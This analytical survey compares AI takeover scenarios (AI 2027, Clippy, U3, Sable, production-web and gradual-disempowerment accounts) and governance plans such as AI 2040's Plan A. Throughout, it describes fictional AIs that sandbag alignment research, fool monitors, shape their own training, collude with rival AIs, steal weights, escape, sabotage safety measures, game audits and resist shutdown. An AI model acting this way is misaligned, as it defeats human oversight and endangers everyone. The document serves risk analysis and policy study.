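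Agent-3 then has to oversee Agent-4 and fails for the same reasons the staff failed to oversee Agent-3. It can't reliably tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety. Agent-4's version of neuralese is as unreadable to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks, so it ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It has almost no concern for what humans want.

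Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it will design Agent-5 as long as the company trusts it. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 while appearing to follow the Spec.

The company finds signs of this. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that read its internal activity show it thinking often about deception and takeover. Any one of these results could be a false alarm. In October, after a whistleblower leaks a memo about the findings, an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The two endings diverge at this vote.

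In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then faces its own alignment problem in building Agent-5, because it has conflicting drives, much as people do, and can't easily tell which of them are its real goals. It avoids the question by giving Agent-5 the single purpose of making the world safe for Agent-4. To build Agent-5, it studies its own circuits and rewrites many of them as something closer to ordinary code. This work takes a lot of thought and relatively little computing power, so it suits a company with 300,000 fast AI researchers and too few chips.

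OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. Two of the three older models that monitor it are obsolete, and the third, Agent-4, is helping it. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, trades favours and becomes indispensable to senior officials, so it does not need a coup. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

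The remaining events follow from Agent-4 designing its successor, Agent-5. In 2028 Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI secretly agree to support each other against their owners. A year later the two countries sign a peace treaty and replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, but it serves the AIs' interests. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The AIs would still win without the arms race and the robot factories, but if people or a loyal AI had designed Agent-5, Agent-4's disloyalty might have remained a serious problem inside one company.

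The plot also depends on the AIs reasoning in neuralese. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in mostly faithful English. They write that misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### What changes in the slowdown ending

In the other ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to send one another messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its work. The versions can't coordinate, so their answers contradict one another and expose enough lies for the company to shut Agent-4 down.

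Its replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English, which slows research considerably. Its multiplier is only 20, whereas Agent-4's had reached 70. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and see how. Hundreds of researchers use it to test new training methods, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and whose thoughts people can also read. Safer-2 helps build Safer-3, a more advanced system whose thoughts Safer-2 can read but people can't. Safer-3's multiplier is 200 in February, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April.

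The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by only about four months, and AI systems still do most of the intellectual work of designing their successors. But in this ending, people can read the reasoning of the first models in the chain and find out why a training method failed before they use it on a more capable model. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the same work would take hundreds of top human researchers many years without AI, so avoiding takeover in this ending also depends on fast automated research.

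This ending also depends on luck. By the time Safer-4 arrives, AIs have written most of the tests and safety arguments, and the human researchers disagree about whether to believe them, knowing that if they are wrong, they won't find out until it is too late. The government has also closed the five next-largest American AI projects and moved most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending as the most likely way for humans to keep control from that starting point, but they don't recommend it.

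### How firmly they believed in 2027

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything in twelve months. They allow a fivefold margin of error for the pace of 2027, so this could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

They were also unsure when it would start. Each considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, but their medians were later. *Comments on “AI 2027”* lists the medians as 2028, 2030 and 2033, and criticises the title for naming an earlier year. If the medians are about right, readers will conclude that the warning was false shortly before they need it. Later revisions moved the medians again.

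Critics can check a precise date, but the title *AI 2027* draws attention to the year, which is less important to the forecast than the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The story would be the same if a superhuman coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence followed nine months later, but not if the coder arrived in 2027 and ten years of slow improvement followed.

### Holding research at a slower pace

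In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a treaty. They consider inspecting data centres and fitting chips with devices that report how the chips are used. Neither government trusts the other, and they agree to nothing until the superintelligences negotiate for them. *AI 2040* starts from a world in which governments reach an agreement in time.

Larsen, Dean and Halstead wrote the scenario with Lifland, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI safety. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, "only in the nick of time", since superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Other countries join, and together they delay superintelligence until 2040. On the podcast Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, Kokotajlo said that writing a plan out as a scenario is a way to test it, because many ambitious proposals fall apart when someone tries to describe them in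 detail.

The central rule forbids a rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated AI research. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, progress would continue "at a more historic pace". AI could still help with research, but governments would prevent accelerations like OpenBrain's jump from a 4x to a 50x multiplier in six months, keeping progress nearer to the pace that human researchers set.

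In the scenario, AI capabilities stay at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, and a full pause follows until 2040. Companies and scientists would use the time to understand their systems and work on alignment before going further. In AI 2027, OpenBrain passes through the same range of ability in a few months.

Companies that train the most advanced models would have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that only serve customers could stay private. Other governments could then see whether a company was breaking the rules, and researchers everywhere could look for faults in its safety work. Publication would also let dozens of companies in several countries catch up, so no single company could gain much by racing in secret.

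Enforcement relies on the same chip shortage that holds back the fictional AIs. In their account of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project with smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. AI 2027 contains a simple version of this argument, in which a hidden site with 5% of a country's computing power does research at about 5% of the usual speed.

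The argument is weaker if a small laboratory could find a much more efficient algorithm without large experiments. The more research depends on thought rather than chips, the faster a secret group of AI researchers could progress. Kokotajlo's assumptions about chips therefore determine both the speed of the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* and whether a ban could hold in *AI 2040*.

Publishing research also has drawbacks. One commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement pointed out that total transparency partly conflicts with protecting a company's secrets from hackers. If countries later abandoned the deal, they couldn't take back what they had published, and every competitor would begin the new race with the same methods.

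Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He prefers it to continuing the race, which he thinks would more likely than not lead to loss of control.

In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander presents the scenario as a minimum standard, meaning that people who propose another AI policy should be able to say where it leads and whether that is at least as good. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections, including that the scenario confuses realistic prediction with aspiration. That is a fair worry about its dates, since Kokotajlo and colleagues say that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. If it came within two, there would be no time to negotiate a deal in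 2029.

### The other plans

*AI 2040* compares its proposal, Plan A, with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, which cover the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. Greenblatt had already used the letters A to D in October 2025, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, to sort the possibilities by how much political will there is to reduce the danger.

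In his Plan B there is no strong international agreement, but the American government helps its companies keep a lead over foreign rivals, and they can use one to three years of that lead to work on safety. In Plan C the government does little, and the leading company uses its lead of some months to slow its own research. In Plan D the leading company isn't willing to slow down, and at most a few dozen concerned employees do what they can with a small share of its computing power. Automated research goes ahead in all three plans, but each leaves less time than the one before to make it safe.

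The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* falls somewhere between Plans B and C. OpenBrain gives up a two-month lead, and the government then gives it most of its rivals' chips so that it can recover. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues no longer expect this. They doubt that whoever is ahead will have much of a lead or will slow down alone. Both doubts count against Plan C in particular, because it has the leading company use up its lead.

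Plan S would go further than Plan A and stop AI progress altogether. In the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one commenter objects that Plan A would still hand the world over to AI in little more than a decade. The main argument for Plan A over Plan S, given by another commenter, is that no agreement against all AI progress could last for thousands of years. When it ended, the world would have to choose among Plans A to D again, perhaps with a stronger China and a harder race. Under Plan A, automated research would continue slowly and in public, and the agreement would still be in place when countries reached superintelligence.

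## Short stories in which one AI system takes over

Three stories about a single AI system place the automation of AI research at different points in the takeover. Gwern's AI does most of its research in the week after it escapes. Clymer's AI automates research inside its company before taking control. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI waits three years to redesign itself, by which time people have already lost. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, the AIs do their research on a company's chips with its approval and turn against it later.

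### Clippy: a training run that escapes

At the start of Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology giant, has written a paper on automated machine learning, and a reviewer wants error bars. To produce them, the researcher starts another run of HQU, a program that searches for learning algorithms by trial and error. HQU begins with basic operations such as matrix multiplication, tries out combinations of them in a large family of simulated games and keeps those that earn more reward. In this way it reinvents layered neural networks and gradient descent, the standard method of training them. It then finds a rule that lets a network learn while it is still playing.

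HQU already automates a narrow piece of AI research, since a program is finding the better methods. The researcher considers the run routine. It uses less than 50,000 petaflop-days of computing power (a petaflop-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Above that level, an international agreement would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval.

At about three in the morning, when nobody is watching the logs, HQU settles on a simpler and better network design and begins to solve a whole class of tasks in a new way. It now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world, which researchers had expected only from models at least 100 times larger than the largest in existence. HQU also works out that its reward is software on a computer, so an agent that controlled the computer could set the reward as high as it liked. Its training text includes an old web page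 about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips, and HQU recognises its own situation in it. It breaks into a badly written website and escapes by copying its 50 terabytes of weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) to the server before the researcher wakes up. Gwern calls it Clippy from here on.

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday | Clippy spreads to other hacked machines and exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency to create money |
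| Saturday | It rents all the cloud computing it can find, using stolen credentials and synthetic faces on video calls |
| Sunday | With over 100 times its earlier computing power, it finds a flaw in Linux and takes over about a billion devices, which raises the gain to over 10,000 times |
| Monday | It trains in simulations, reads the research literature and destroys a government AI that has noticed it |
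| Tuesday | It is training a successor 1,000 times its size |
| Thursday | Much of the internet shuts down to stop it, and the successor, Clippy2, comes online |

Clippy at first uses its rented machines for search rather than for training a better model, because they are of many kinds and have slow connections to one another. In search, it plays out many possible plans in its model of the world and picks the best. Gwern's rule of thumb is that ten times as much search adds about 200 Elo points, the unit for rating chess players, which turns an even chance of winning into about 75%. By that rule, a hundredfold increase adds 400 points and raises the chance to about 91%.

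Clippy starts deliberate AI research on Monday, when many of its copies read every paper they can find and look for ideas to combine. By Tuesday it has done more research than all of humanity on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training. It finds a training method that has more overhead at the outset but, for a model this large, does decades of training in days. With ordinary methods, training would have taken so long that people would have shut the network down first.

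Gwern gives no progress multiplier, but his figures allow a rough estimate. If "decades" means 20 years and the training lasts from Tuesday to Thursday, the new method is about 3,650 times faster, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. At Aschenbrenner's trend of half an order of magnitude a year, people would need about seven years to find an improvement that large. Clippy needs about two days, so its multiplier is above 1,000, compared with 50 for Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

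Hardware contributes even more. HQU trained for a day on 4,096 specialised chips, each worth about eight ordinary devices, or roughly 33,000 device-days. Clippy can use half of its billion devices for research for seven days, or 3.5 billion device-days, about 100,000 times as much. Clippy can expand this way because it steals machines that are already running, while a company has to wait for chips to be manufactured and installed.

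Gwern writes that Clippy1 was good only for basic security research, while its successor, Clippy2, matches the best human brains at almost everything. The killing starts only once Clippy2 exists. Clippy might have survived without a successor, since by Sunday it has copies on too many machines for anyone to delete them all, but it would have had much less chance of defeating people.

The one-week pace is partly Clippy's choice. It considers lying low, because a stealthy takeover over years or decades would have better odds if nobody has noticed its escape. But it can't tell whether anyone has noticed, and as a single copy it could be wiped out at once, so it hurries. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes.

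The government AI that notices Clippy, LevAIthan, is about 100 times larger than HQU, and its designers have made it much safer. They split it into many sub-models, each less capable than a person, that communicate in readable text, and they randomly swap in humans so that the sub-models can't pass hidden messages. The humans slow the system down, and it takes most of Monday to conclude that its overseers should press the emergency button. The managers run it a second time to check, and hijacked drones arrive before that run finishes.

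### Objections to a one-week takeover

In a comment on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a reader who had written software for supercomputers called Clippy's move to scattered cloud machines absurd. He thought Clippy couldn't come within five orders of magnitude of its original performance. Machines inside a supercomputer can exchange data in under 100 nanoseconds, whereas distant data centres need tens of milliseconds, at least 100,000 times as long. Gwern replied that the commenter had ignored existing techniques for running neural networks across many machines.

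The objection is stronger against training than against search, because machines that search separately rarely need to communicate, while machines that train one model together have to keep sharing what they have learned. In the story, one such exchange takes several hours, so Clippy learns from billions of examples at a time and takes very large steps. To arrive by Thursday, Clippy2 has to be finished in perhaps a dozen exchanges, which makes that the hardest date in the story to believe.

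Other commenters accepted the digital part of the story but doubted the physical part. One pointed out that making new things takes factories and physical labour, and that an AI which attacks openly gives people a reason to switch everything off. Gwern replied that the story also has nuclear war and plagues ordered from gene-synthesis companies, that Russia had failed to cut off Ukraine's internet, and that computers alone need far less electricity than a whole civilisation. The second commenter conceded that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted that it would survive for long afterwards, because rebuilding mining, power generation and repair with existing robots would take years. This is the better argument, since the danger to people remains and the only doubt is how soon an AI could do without them.

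*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* criticises what it calls a "single actor world". It argues that if a general model can find new security flaws, thousands of specialised models must have found them earlier, so the vulnerable machines would already be patched or under someone else's control. Large purchases of computing power would also run into identity checks. Commenters replied that general models have often beaten specialised ones, that companies sell security flaws to governments instead of reporting them, and that an AI could hire people to attend meetings. One commenter still found it "somewhat implausible" that one engineer's run would produce Clippy in a world without many strong specialised models. If those models had existed, Clippy would have captured far fewer devices and taken longer to do everything it did with the computing power.

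### U3: research inside the company

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) starts in early 2025 with AI models that can operate a computer. Their abilities grow faster and faster, leading to a far more powerful successor, U3. U3's developer trains it in self-improvement loops, in which each version of the AI does work that makes the next version better. U3 soon automates research and development throughout the company.

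People at the company worry about U3's goals and can't follow its internal thoughts, but they mostly ignore the problem because of competition from other companies and countries. U3 develops goals of its own while still appearing cooperative. These goals do little visible harm while U3 is a researcher. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's computers, sabotages the safety measures and spreads to rival countries and to independent networks that nobody supervises.

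The AI system then uses false intelligence to start a conventional war between the major powers and releases engineered diseases. Some are mirror-life pathogens, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. The system uses hidden industrial bases and human collaborators to outpace what is left of the governments, and eventually confines the few survivors.

Like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, U3 does research for a company that can't read its thoughts. Agent-4 leaves the takeover to its successor, whereas U3 is the product of self-improvement and carries out the takeover itself. All U3's later moves depend on superintelligence, which the story would not have without automated research.

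Clymer offers the two-year timetable as a worst case rather than a forecast, but it requires a software intelligence explosion at the fast end of what people expect. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill estimates that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years of progress at current rates in a single year. If he means AI progress as a whole and algorithms supply half of it, algorithmic progress alone would have to run at 6 to 10 times its current rate. He puts the probability of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%.

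If U3 took over the research at the start of 2026, then on MacAskill's best guess the company would have by early 2027 the model it would otherwise have had between 2029 and 2031. Readers who think such a model would be superintelligent can accept Clymer's pace without expecting an extreme explosion, but readers who think superintelligence is decades away at the current rate of progress would have to expect one to accept that pace.

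### Sable: an AI with an alignment problem of its own

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their story is about Sable, a model that the company Galvanic has just finished training. Sable has a long-term memory, thinks in vectors instead of words, and works better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic tests it overnight on mathematical problems, using 200,000 chips for 16 hours.

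AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces passages from the book that give the amount of thinking. Each chip produces 100 vectors a second, so the total is

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

If each vector were worth only one English word, a person would need some 14,000 years to think them all.

Sable assigns about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gather knowledge and improve its own ways of thinking. After an hour its thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors, which learned to recognise dangerous thoughts in their old form, no longer catch them. Sable has no internet access, but it knows that the engineers will use gradient descent the next day to reinforce whatever thinking solved the problems. So while it works, it repeats the thoughts it wants its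 future copies to have. It leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved to avoid attracting attention.

The engineers then reinforce these thoughts and release Sable to corporate customers. People run the training as usual, but Sable has chosen part of what it learns.

The copies at customers' offices begin to cooperate, steal Sable's weights from Galvanic and obtain 2,000 chips, one hundredth of the number in the overnight test. Sable tries to improve itself there but runs into the same problem as its makers. Gradient descent would change its goals, and it isn't yet clever enough to rewrite itself by hand and keep them, so it waits.

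Sable does build other models in the meantime. When Galvanic is about to make a smaller and cheaper version called Sable-mini, Sable breaks in and replaces the new model's weights with ones of its own design. It also makes specialist models that are each smarter than Sable in a single field but can only follow orders. One of them designs a virus that gives people cancer.

Sable spends the first months gathering money, contacts and robots, and then sabotages the training runs of rival AI companies. After a virus spreads, the world devotes every available chip to Sable-mini, which can work out a personal cure in an hour. Human researchers are still making algorithmic progress, now on Sable's behalf, and they halve that time within a week. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, with especially heavy losses among AI researchers, and people no longer resist handing jobs to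 AI.

Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand how its own mind works. It can now write a smarter version of itself with the same memories and preferences, and each new version does the same until one is a superintelligence. The superintelligence takes about a week to develop molecular factories better than the ones in living cells. Humans lost control long before this redesign, which explains how the last people die and how the superintelligence spreads to other stars.

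Yudkowsky and Soares slowed the story down on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They consider it entirely plausible that if Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, superintelligence would have followed easily. They present only the ending as a prediction, not the steps or dates.

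### Whether Sable depends on a sudden jump

Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, that the book relies on a fast takeoff from below human level to above it. She found two sentences about this takeoff in the introduction and no defence of it. Progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws so far, and if that continues, people will be able to learn from weaker systems before they face a dangerous one.

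Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the story was written with an AI that can't improve itself much until people have lost, so that the argument wouldn't need an intelligence explosion. He added that steady progress can also be fast, as in *AI 2027*, where forecasters extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

Collier agreed in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been inaccurate, but she still objected that Sable gains a new ability and a new desire to escape overnight. One commenter answered that the book describes 2024 models that already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable differs from them in being clever enough to succeed. The same commenter counted three technical advances behind Sable and thought previous generations of models had brought about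 as many. Another commenter conceded more to Collier, saying that Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats the monitors within the same hour, which a more gradual story might have avoided. This commenter added that a change in Sable's thinking could also defeat the monitors without making it smarter.

Harms is right that self-improvement comes too late in the plot for the argument to depend on it. Collier is still right about the overnight change, because Galvanic has no weaker Sable that tries the same thing and fails in public. The jump is smaller in AI in Context's 40-minute video version, where Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and fine-tunes its own weights, much like a larger version of current models. This shows that the plot doesn't need new architectures, though it doesn't show that the overnight escape is likely.

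Collier also questioned the biology. The biologists she asked doubted that anyone could engineer such things without many rounds of real experiments, which would take a long time to set up. If they are right, Sable would need years instead of months, and people might discover it in that time. Harms had already argued that slower progress wouldn't make a misaligned superintelligence safe, because people would still get only one attempt with a system able to take over.

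### Automation before and after the escape

The three stories differ most usefully in where the AI is when it does the research.

| | Clippy | U3 | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research before the AI is out of control | A narrow automated search | Research throughout the company | Sable improves how it thinks for one night |
| AI research afterwards | A few days of research lead to Clippy2 | Mostly used for the takeover, not for new models | Smaller and specialised models, then a full redesign after three years |
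| Computing power | Stolen, about 100,000 times the original run | The company's | 2,000 chips at first, then machines all over the world |
| Would people lose without a smarter successor? | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |

Before an AI escapes, the company decides how many chips its AI researchers get and can take those chips away. Governments can inspect the company, and rules like those in *AI 2040* can limit the pace of research. Such rules might have stopped U3, but they wouldn't have affected HQU unless governments had also limited small experiments, because HQU's run stayed below the reporting threshold.

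Once an AI escapes, rules about research no longer constrain it, and security matters more. MoogleBook's alarms didn't go off when 50 terabytes left the building, and Galvanic lost an eight-terabyte file. The escaped AI is still limited by the need to find chips without anyone noticing. Clippy risks detection to gain a billion devices, while Sable stays hidden and starts with a hundredth of the chips it had in its test.

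A misaligned AI is also freer to refuse to build its successor once it has escaped. Sable can wait three years because it controls Sable-mini and sabotages everyone else's models. U3 and Agent-4 work for companies that plan to have a better model soon. If either AI refused to help, its company could train a successor without it, with goals that might suit neither the AI nor the company. An AI still inside a company therefore has a reason to build a successor before it knows how to pass on its goals. Clippy has escaped and could wait, but it trains Clippy2 from scratch within days, and Gwern doesn't explain why it expects the new model to share its goals.

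## Accounts in which humans lose control gradually

Clippy, U3 and Sable deceive the people around them. In the accounts by Critch, Christiano, and Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems mostly do the jobs people gave them, and people still end up with no say over their future. No AI in these accounts gains control by building a better successor. AI systems do some AI research in Critch's and Christiano's stories, but it is only one of many kinds of work they take over.

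### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several versions of one story. In the first, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and software companies use it to make "management assistants". The software reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff and settle some disputes, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

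The most automated companies negotiate faster than others, so they trade more and more with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers have received generous retirement packages.

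At first people do well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Each company roughly tries to produce as much as it can, but its real objective is encoded in parameters that nobody can interpret, left over from the early days of the boom. The companies abandon slow, human-run banks for digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Lawsuits fail because competition law requires harm to consumers, and prices are low. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against humanity, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The web of companies uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

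Critch then varies the story. In a second version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one person wanders off for a while. In the production web, competition keeps the process going.

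In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding first, which matters because the AI coders help build the next model. The order of automation does not affect the outcome in Critch's stories.

A fourth version is much faster. It features automated traders, which Critch calls decentralised autonomous organisations.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | A company launches a digital currency and free software for building traders that earn it |
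| Day 60 | Developers have released dozens of traders |
| Day 90 | Many traders deal very reliably with human institutions, and many run their own AI research |
| Day 150 | The traders have deals with almost every major company |
| Months 6–12 | One trader buys into property companies and builds free houses, which makes people reluctant to regulate |
| Year 2 | Three traders begin to cover the planet with factories that build more factories |

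AI research plays a larger part in this story, since the traders use it to improve their bargaining position and to design machines for mines and factories. But the fastest growth is in physical production. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day. If materials lasted, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch takes no position on how fast such events could really happen.

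### Judging machines by their results

In Christiano's story, which he published a week after Critch's, machine learning spreads through the whole economy. It runs factories, warehouses and building sites, chooses investments, and designs drones. AI systems also design and test new AI systems and order giant computing clusters, which automated investors finance and robots build. Research automation comes early, but it isn't the reason people lose control, and Christiano never describes what one generation of models passes on to the next.

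The problems begin when people can no longer tell a good factory design or investment plan from a bad one and start judging AI systems by results, such as whether profits rise and whether cities survive simulated attacks. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and fake the signals coming out of it.

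People respond to each failure by adding cameras, auditing the auditors and penalising any fraud discovered later. The AI systems learn to ensure that nothing ever looks wrong, which for a while has nearly the same results as ensuring that nothing is wrong. Meanwhile, machines take over building the sensors, communication links and auditing systems. AI watchdogs still issue warnings, but people can't tell the real ones from the false ones and stop reacting. Any country that stopped automating on its own would become militarily irrelevant.

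Eventually the measuring system fails, and no report records the failure. Machines seize the sensors and data centres, permanently replace the training data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano guesses that getting from a "kind of weird" world to a singularity would take 3 to 30 years. His story is set near the 3-year end, which feels a bit fast to him. He thinks a much faster takeoff would be much scarier, and a much slower one would give people time to solve the problems. The speed of AI progress matters in his account, even though no successor plots against anyone. He also told a commenter that AI systems would be more likely to have time to solve alignment or help people reorganise the world in a takeoff lasting several years, though his story assumes that they don't.

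### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever seeks power. Their account has no final seizure of control. They also published a conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that large institutions serve people fairly well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because the institutions can't function without human labour and thought. Co-author David Duvenaud told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". If AI does the work, governments and companies lose that reason to look after people.

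The charity's profile, *Gradual disempowerment*, describes how the change might begin. A financial firm or a politician adopts AI and does well, so competitors follow. Later a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Officials don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. The AI systems follow instructions throughout, but the measures of success they pursue don't quite match what is good for people.

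In the economy, people earn money by working and influence production by spending it. If AI does nearly every job better, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, though people might still live on investments or a basic income. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off while AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions. If people's spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, for example, they would be richer, but their share of all spending would be a fifth of what it was. Output could grow enormously while most of it went into computing centres and calculations that mean nothing to humans. In the harsher version, people also become poorer in absolute terms.

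**In culture**, AI systems could come to produce most of what people read and watch. Ideologies that stopped their followers from working or staying alive have tended to lose out to others, but once AI does the work, they no longer put a society at an economic disadvantage. Media companies could also use AI to make their products more addictive, which might change what people want and how they vote.

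Governments need people's taxes, work and consent. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the administration, a government could neglect its citizens without weakening itself. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue, and recommends taxing AI systems' output before governments lose the incentive to act. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend much of their oil money on their citizens, who have little say in government, so they look more like cases of relative disempowerment. A token tax would also make governments more dependent on AI for revenue, so it would help only if the law specified in advance who gets the money.

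Losing control in one domain can cause humans to lose it in the others. Rich companies have always influenced governments, and companies run by AI could do so too. In a reply to critics, one co-author worried most that people would come to support handing power to AI as quickly as possible.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff and AI-enabled coups, wrote the critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In the discussion that followed, he asked why the three domains wouldn't reinforce one another for the better, since they all start out serving people fairly well. He accepted that competition could push people to hand decisions to AI, and thought this explained the danger better than the interaction between domains.

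### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated tool to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. The most common severe risk was false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

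Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including emojis and when to send them, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

Among conversations on which users gave feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations better than average, which counts against the view that consumers will reject AI products that are bad for them.

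The study is weak evidence for the thesis of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It measures a risk within single conversations, mostly without showing what people did next, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions that no longer need people. Two of the study's four researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also wrote that paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic when the study came out. The researchers do suggest how the risk in conversations could extend to institutions. In their account, people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, institutions could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone entirely.

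### What the thesis assumes about AI research

Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss whether AI will automate AI research. Their argument requires AI systems that outperform people at most work, but it does not depend on whether humans or machines produce the improvements. They do not describe a takeoff, a rate of improvement, or a model designing its successor. The phrase "incremental AI development" in the subtitle means that the argument does not require a sudden jump in ability, though it does not rule one out.

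The paper also gives no time scale of its own. Its only dates come from a 2024 essay by Critch that it quotes. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in December 2025, Duvenaud discussed the process as happening after AGI, so it could follow an intelligence explosion.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to supply the missing rates. In its model, governments delegate work to AI, lose the skills to do it themselves and eventually can't take it back. Sahoo assumes that institutional capacity erodes by 8% a year, which by itself would halve it in a little over eight years. Sahoo also tests rates from 3% to 15%, which would halve it in 4 to 23 years. The evidence behind the 8% is mixed. It includes a study in which people who relied on AI lost 10% to 15% of a skill each month, and at that rate an institution would lose half its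 capacity within seven months. These figures come from research on people and organisations, so they don't show how the process would change if AI improved faster.

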